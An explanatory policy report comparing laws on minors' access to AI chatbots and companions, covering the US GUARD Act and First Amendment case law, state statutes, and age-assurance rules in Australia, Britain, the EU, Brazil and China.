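The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 in April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. The amended bill would still bar minors from AI companions, but it defines AI companions more narrowly. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show lasting affection for the user, respond to emotional disclosures, or both keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

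Character.AI's characters plainly fit the definition. ChatGPT might too, at least for a teenager who confides in it every night, because part of the definition depends on what the user discloses. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot was simulating a relationship or just answering politely.

The GUARD Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until they verified that the user was an adult. They would also have to check new users at sign-up and repeat the checks periodically. Adults who had not been checked could not use a companion at all, whereas New York's law still allows them a restricted chatbot.

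A reasonable check would have to establish "with reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult, so a typed birth date would not be enough. The bill would accept identity documents, accounts tied to them, or any other "commercially reasonable method", which could include facial age estimation. California's age signal would probably not qualify, because it relies on the age someone entered.

Other parts of the bill cover all consumer chatbots. Each would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is an AI, and none could claim to be a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Companies would face fines of up to $250,000 per offence for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or coerces them into suicide or violence. State laws that protect users at least as well would remain in force, so the Act would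 not exempt companies from New York's list.

The GUARD Act has not become law. In mid-November, senators still saw the annual defence bill as a way to pass online safety legislation, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a competing bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal child safety and privacy duties for chatbot companies (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

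### What the Supreme Court allowed in *Paxton*

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. OpenAI may refuse to write a gory scene for a 16-year-old for any reason, but a state that requires OpenAI to refuse has to justify that requirement.

How hard it is for a state to defend a law that restricts speech depends on the test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and must show that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Courts usually apply this test to laws that single out speech for its content, and most of those laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. The state needs an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

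In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law and upheld it by six votes to three. The law requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, as the Court had held in 1968, and that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as requiring proof of age. The majority reasoned that the law burdens adults only incidentally, because their right to see the material doesn't include a right to see it without proving their age.

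Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues. She argued that the Texas law should have had to pass strict scrutiny because it restricts speech that adults are entitled to see, based on the content of that speech.

Material is obscene for minors only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive for minors and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. Violence alone does not make material obscene. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. None of the chatbot laws described here mentions gore, and a law that did would face strict scrutiny under *Brown*. OpenAI will probably continue to set the limit for the young novelist's fight scene.

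### Rulings on social media and app stores

Lower courts have disagreed about age laws that reach beyond pornography. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while a challenge continued. The Court gave no reasons, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on children under 14 holding accounts on platforms with addictive features. The appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw the law as aimed at those features rather than at what people say.

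California's SB 976, which restricts addictive feeds for minors, has mostly survived in court so far. In September 2025 another appeals court blocked a provision on displaying "likes" but left the main restrictions on feeds in place. It declined to rule on the law's age checks, which were not due to start until 2027.

Texas fared worse in court with a law that required app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for each download by a minor. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked it shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door. He applied strict scrutiny because the law covered apps of all kinds, almost all of them full of protected speech.

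All four are early rulings in ongoing cases, so they are only a rough guide to how courts will treat chatbot laws. But they suggest that a state does better in court when it restricts a design feature than when it requires an age check for everything.

### Does *Paxton* reach chatbots?

States can argue that if adults have no right to avoid an age check on a pornography site, they have none on a chatbot that can produce the same material on request. States can also argue that they are not regulating speech. The judge in the *Garcia* case was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. If a chatbot is a product with dangerous design features, a law against those features resembles a toy safety standard.

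Opponents can reply that *Paxton* depended on minors having no right to the obscene material on the Texas sites. Minors do have a right to most of what a chatbot writes, such as an explanation of geometry or advice about a bullying friend, and *Paxton* gives a state no power to keep it from them. The *Garcia* ruling also helps states less than it seems to, because the judge left open whether chatbot output is speech and allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

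The opponents have the better reading of *Paxton*, but that doesn't make every chatbot law unconstitutional. SB 243's notices are probably the safest requirement, because courts give states more room to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. Limits on daily use and push notifications apply regardless of what the chatbot writes, so they should face a less strict test. The ban on encouraging suicide depends on content, but a state has a compelling interest in preventing suicide.

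New York's clauses on flattery and opinions look much weaker. They restrict speech because of its content, and neither flattery nor an opinion about an essay is obscene. New York could defend the clause on posing as a human as a rule against deceiving children, but a compliment isn't deceptive just because it is kind. Even the ban on sexually explicit content goes further than *Paxton*, since it has no exception for work with serious literary value for a 17-year-old.

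The GUARD Act is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than New York's law in one respect, because it would require an age check to use a companion at all, not just particular features. But it covers fewer chatbots. A court might treat the Act as the appeals court treated Florida's ban if it saw companions mainly as a design that makes users dependent, but it would probably follow *Brown* if it saw them as interactive fiction.

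Adam's Law raises a different difficulty because it lets a company avoid checking ages by giving every user the child protections. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling books unsuitable for young people because it left adults with only what was fit for children. California can answer that the law doesn't force any company to choose that option. That answer is convincing as long as companies can check ages with something as easy as a signal from a phone, but it would be less convincing if the state required passports.

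No court appears to have decided yet whether such a state chatbot law is constitutional. Orrick's list of California laws, updated on 10 November 2026, records the injunction against part of SB 976 but none against SB 243 or SB 1119. New York's law is an obvious target for a legal challenge once it takes effect in January. New York's law and Adam's Law both provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a court could strike down New York's ban on flattery and leave its ban on encouraging suicide in force.

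## What Australia, Britain, the European Union and other countries require

The First Amendment makes it hard for American states to keep violent stories from minors. Australia has no such obstacle, and its chatbot rules cover violence as well as sex. Britain requires stronger proof of age than Australia, but its rules don't cover some chatbots. The European Union's main rules on protecting minors online barely apply to private chatbots. A company that offers one chatbot worldwide has to either follow the strictest rule everywhere or treat users differently by country.

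### Australia: block the material or check ages

Nine Age-Restricted Material Codes set out how online services in Australia must keep minors away from adult material. Industry associations drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner registered them, which made them enforceable. In June 2025, eSafety asked for changes to the May draft, partly because it thought the measures for companion chatbots did not go far enough. It later registered six codes that cover services including generative AI and companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*.

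The codes that apply to chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* gives later deadlines for some other services. App stores, for example, had until 9 September to introduce age checks for apps rated R18+ (adults only).

eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) lists the content the codes cover: pornography, high-impact violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The categories come from the national classification scheme that Australia already uses to restrict such material to adults. The young novelist's knife fight could therefore be a legal matter in Australia. But the codes concentrate on images and video, and it is unclear how violent a written scene would have to be.

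A chatbot company's duty depends on what its product can generate, not on what a particular user requests. The company can either stop the chatbot from generating the restricted material or check users' ages. Blocking the material for everyone is often cheaper, so a law meant to preserve adults' access to legal material may still lead companies to withhold it from them.

Companies that check ages can choose any method that is accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and the codes don't require government ID. This flexibility suits Australia, whose technology trial found that no single method works well at every age. It also lets companies judge how many missed minors are acceptable, unless eSafety disagrees.

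The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies to a company that breaches a direction to comply, so a first failure does not automatically lead to a fine. eSafety says it will pursue systemic failures rather than single incidents. It made chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material one of its first priorities for 2026.

### How four companion services responded

eSafety had begun questioning companion services before the new rules applied to them. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. eSafety found that none of the four had meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on self-declaration or app store ratings. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when a user's messages mentioned self-harm.

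eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 8 per cent had used an AI companion. The regulator estimates that this represents about 200,000 children nationally. Far more had used a general AI assistant, and eSafety says the two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart.

In response, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed chat from its under-18 version. Chub AI blocked Australian users. Chai replaced free chat with a paid subscription, while Nomi only promised more age checks.

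eSafety considers these changes positive, and it obtained them by asking questions rather than by fining anyone. They are not equally useful, however. A subscription shows that someone can pay, and many teenagers have a debit card. Chub AI's withdrawal keeps out Australian children who don't know how to hide their location, but it also shuts out every adult.

### Britain: a demanding standard of proof

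Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance. The communications regulator, Ofcom, decides what meets this standard. Its *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024, updated June 2025) lists seven methods that can qualify, though the list is not exhaustive.

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Open banking | The user's bank confirms that the user is an adult |
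| Photo ID matching | A document and a picture of the person presenting it |
| Facial age estimation | The user's face |
| Mobile network check | The phone company's record of whether the user is an adult |
| Credit card check | A card that only adults can hold in Britain |
| Digital identity service | A stored proof of age or identity |
| Email-based age estimation | Where else the user's email address appears |

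Ofcom does not accept age checks based on self-declaration, terms of service that forbid children to join, or payment cards that minors can hold. Chai's paywall would therefore not qualify in Britain if it accepted debit cards.

A company that chooses a method from the list must also show that its check is accurate in laboratory tests and robust in real use, including against tricks that children can easily try. The results must be reproducible, rest on trustworthy evidence and avoid significant bias. A company that estimates age must use a challenge age, Ofcom's term for a buffer age. The check must come before the user can see any pornography, and the site must not steer children towards VPNs.

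Ofcom's summary of the standard includes no maximum error rate. Facial age estimation algorithms differ so much in accuracy that two companies could both use an accepted method and let in very different numbers of minors.

ChatGPT normally combines a stated birth date with age prediction, which would probably not be enough for pornography. Ofcom has warned about social media companies that rely on this combination, which it calls passive age inference, according to *Age assurance*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of a 2026 Ofcom report. If OpenAI ever let British adults generate explicit pictures, it could require a Persona check first, because Persona's checks use methods on Ofcom's list.

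In an Internet Matters survey cited by the British government, 32 per cent of children admitted getting past an age check. The most common method was giving a false birth date, which 13 per cent of 9- to 16-year-olds had done, while 9 per cent had borrowed someone's account. Ofcom's standard rules out relying on a typed birth date, but a child who borrows an adult's account after the adult has passed the check may never face one.

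### Which chatbots British law misses

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it doesn't let users interact with one another, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that answers only from its training may be exempt from the Act, while the same model with web search is covered. The rule on publishing pornography applies to images, video and audio, so a text-only service that writes explicit stories appears to fall outside it, although another part of the Act might apply. The text-only adult mode that OpenAI shelved would have been a test case for this limit.

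The gap became a political issue in early 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Grok was available both inside the social network X and as a separate app, and the images harmed the people in them whichever version was used. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the images, and another into a company called Novi over its AI service Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. But in February Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the separate app, because the Act doesn't regulate every chatbot, as explained by CREATe, a British research centre.

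The government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots popular with children, so the gap may affect fewer children than the Grok case suggests. It could still matter a great deal for children who use small companion apps.

Ofcom's fines over age checks show how it may treat chatbot companies. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it had fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for failing to answer a binding request for information. The provider introduced checks. Later that month Ofcom (2026) began investigating the company that runs Pornhub, so companies that have age checks can still be investigated.

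### Britain's new rules for chatbots

Two Acts passed in 2026 let ministers change the rules by regulation, without another Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. The government has since announced plans for chatbots in stages.

On 15 June the British government said that "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or role-play, would have to enforce a minimum age of 18, and that other chatbots would have to restrict similar features for minors, according to *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A teenager could still use a general chatbot, but the company would have to confirm that a user was at least 18 before turning on sexually explicit features. The law firm CMS reports the objection that a rule about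 sexual or romantic chatbots may miss general companion apps, where users create their own characters and can become just as dependent on them.

The department's fuller response, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), followed in July. It promised mandatory breaks for under-18s on chatbots, with experts to advise on how often and how long. It said the government might ban children from certain chatbots that give harmful mental health advice if other safeguards failed. Chatbots for business or customer service would be exempt. Of the adults who answered the full consultation, 80 per cent saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 21. The agreement between the age groups is notable, though people who answer a consultation are not a random sample.

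In December the culture department, DCMS, opened a consultation on closing gaps in the law on AI chatbots (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). It runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. Companies newly covered would have to assess and reduce the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

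This proposal would extend only the Act's duties on illegal content to standalone chatbots that it doesn't already cover. Encouraging suicide is illegal in Britain, so these chatbots would have to guard against it. Instructions for an eating disorder are harmful to children but usually legal, so the chatbots would usually not have to guard against them. Services already under the Act have to protect children from both.

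According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the government laid the first regulations on children's access before Parliament on 8 December. They raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16, starting on 26 May 2027. The minimum age for romantic chatbots and the mandatory breaks still need separate regulations, which the government promised in its July response to introduce within a year.

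### The European Union: duties for platforms

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The law does not list those measures, but the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that list some. Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes that list as non-exhaustive.

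Companies don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duty to protect minors, as the National Law Review explains. A company that ignores them needs another convincing way to meet that duty. For pornography and gambling, the guidelines recommend age checks that are accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory. The EU's own age verification app is one way to do this. A platform can't avoid the duty by calling itself adults-only if children can get in, according to CADE's *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act*.

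The rules fit chatbots poorly. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't disseminated to the public, so Article 28 probably doesn't apply to it. The article can apply when a chatbot is part of a social network, or when a companion app lets users publish their characters for others to talk to. Britain's law has a similar gap, but ministers there have the power to close it.

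The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA* notes that the guidelines also exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated the platform as very large. The exemption spares start-ups a costly duty, but some of the riskiest companion services are small. Two of the four services that eSafety questioned had nobody working on safety, and an exemption based on size would favour such companies.

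In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents. The resolution is not binding, and a minimum age would require new legislation.

Some member states go further on pornography. Tech Policy Press reports that Germany has long required age-check systems that its regulators approve, and that France's media regulator can block sites that don't comply. Advance approval gives a company more certainty than Ofcom's four criteria, but it can delay the use of better methods. Blocking works against a foreign site that ignores fines, though users can get round it with a VPN.

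### Brazil and China

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, which took effect in March 2026, covers digital products and services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. A private chatbot popular with teenagers can therefore fall under the law whether or not it counts as a platform, even if it has no web search and no way to share content. Services cannot rely on users to declare their own age when restricting material unsuitable for under-18s. The statute also requires app stores and operating systems to provide age signals, much as California will from 2027. Fines can reach 50 million reais, roughly $9 million, per violation.

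China's rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Minors would have needed a guardian's explicit consent to use these services for emotional companionship. Companies would also have had to recognise likely minors who had not given their age, move them to a special mode and let them appeal. OpenAI chose a similar arrangement for ChatGPT.

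Like New York's law, the Chinese draft focused on the user's relationship with the chatbot more than on particular content. It also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, whatever the user's age. But companies that have to recognise minors from their behaviour and give guardians reports on their use must monitor conversations closely, and chatbot users in China have particular reason to worry about who else may see the results of that monitoring.

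### What each design leaves open

Australia's codes specify the material to keep from minors but let companies choose how to check age. That works if the regulator investigates weak checks, as eSafety has done. Ofcom's standard describes the check in much more detail. It is easier to enforce, since Ofcom can easily see that a pornography site asks only for a birth date, but it doesn't apply to chatbots outside the Act. The EU mostly leaves companies to assess the risk and choose proportionate measures. This approach can adapt to new products, but it relies on companies that may not have looked for problems.

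Most laws combine more than one design. Britain also requires risk assessments, and its planned limit on romantic chatbots would restrict a kind of product for minors. For companion chatbots, which services a law covers seems to matter more than exactly how strong the age check is. A facial check that misses 5 per cent of minors protects many more children than a perfect check that the riskiest service doesn't have to use.

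### When one country's rule becomes the default

A company that runs one chatbot worldwide and wants to let adults make explicit pictures must check ages or block the pictures in Australia, and must use a highly effective age check in Britain. From January 2027, New York's law will also bar sexually explicit content for users whose ages the company hasn't checked. A careful face check with a high threshold, and a document or another method as a fallback, would probably satisfy all three.

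The company could require that check everywhere, but it has a strong reason to keep it local, because checks cost money and drive users away. Suppose it has 100 million adult users, 4 million of them in Britain, and 5 per cent of adults would leave rather than take the check. It would lose 200,000 users by checking only those in Britain and 5 million by checking everyone.

Limits on content are more likely than identity checks to spread from one country to others. A company can train one model to refuse explicit images in every country, which saves it from maintaining several versions. If explicit images bring in little money, the company may apply the strictest country's rule everywhere, and an adult in Canada would then be unable to make them even though no Canadian law requires that limit.

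VPNs also give companies a reason to apply a single rule across countries. A 15-year-old in Manchester can use a VPN to appear to be in Toronto and avoid a check that applies only in Britain, and Ofcom expects companies to guard against workarounds that are easily available to children. The British government has decided not to put an age limit on VPNs and has instead asked Ofcom to research how services can detect them.

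Character.AI has mixed the two approaches, announcing a single ban on open-ended chat for minors but introducing age checks country by country. Until the checks reached a country, the ban there depended largely on users being honest about their age.

OpenAI also keeps the basic protections in ChatGPT for Teens the same across countries but varies the proof an adult needs to leave it. Italy is the only country OpenAI names where Persona may require both a selfie and a document, so someone there who looks 50 may have to upload a passport to read a scene that a selfie alone would unlock elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but it has more cause for caution in Italy than in most countries because the data protection authority there temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly for having no age check.

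Local rules can also favour companies with old accounts. The British government expects many adults to avoid a new age check under its social media limit because they have held an account for more than 16 years, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). If regulators accepted the same evidence for chatbots, Google could use it for many Gemini users who have had a Google account since the 2000s. OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in 2022, could not do so before 2038.
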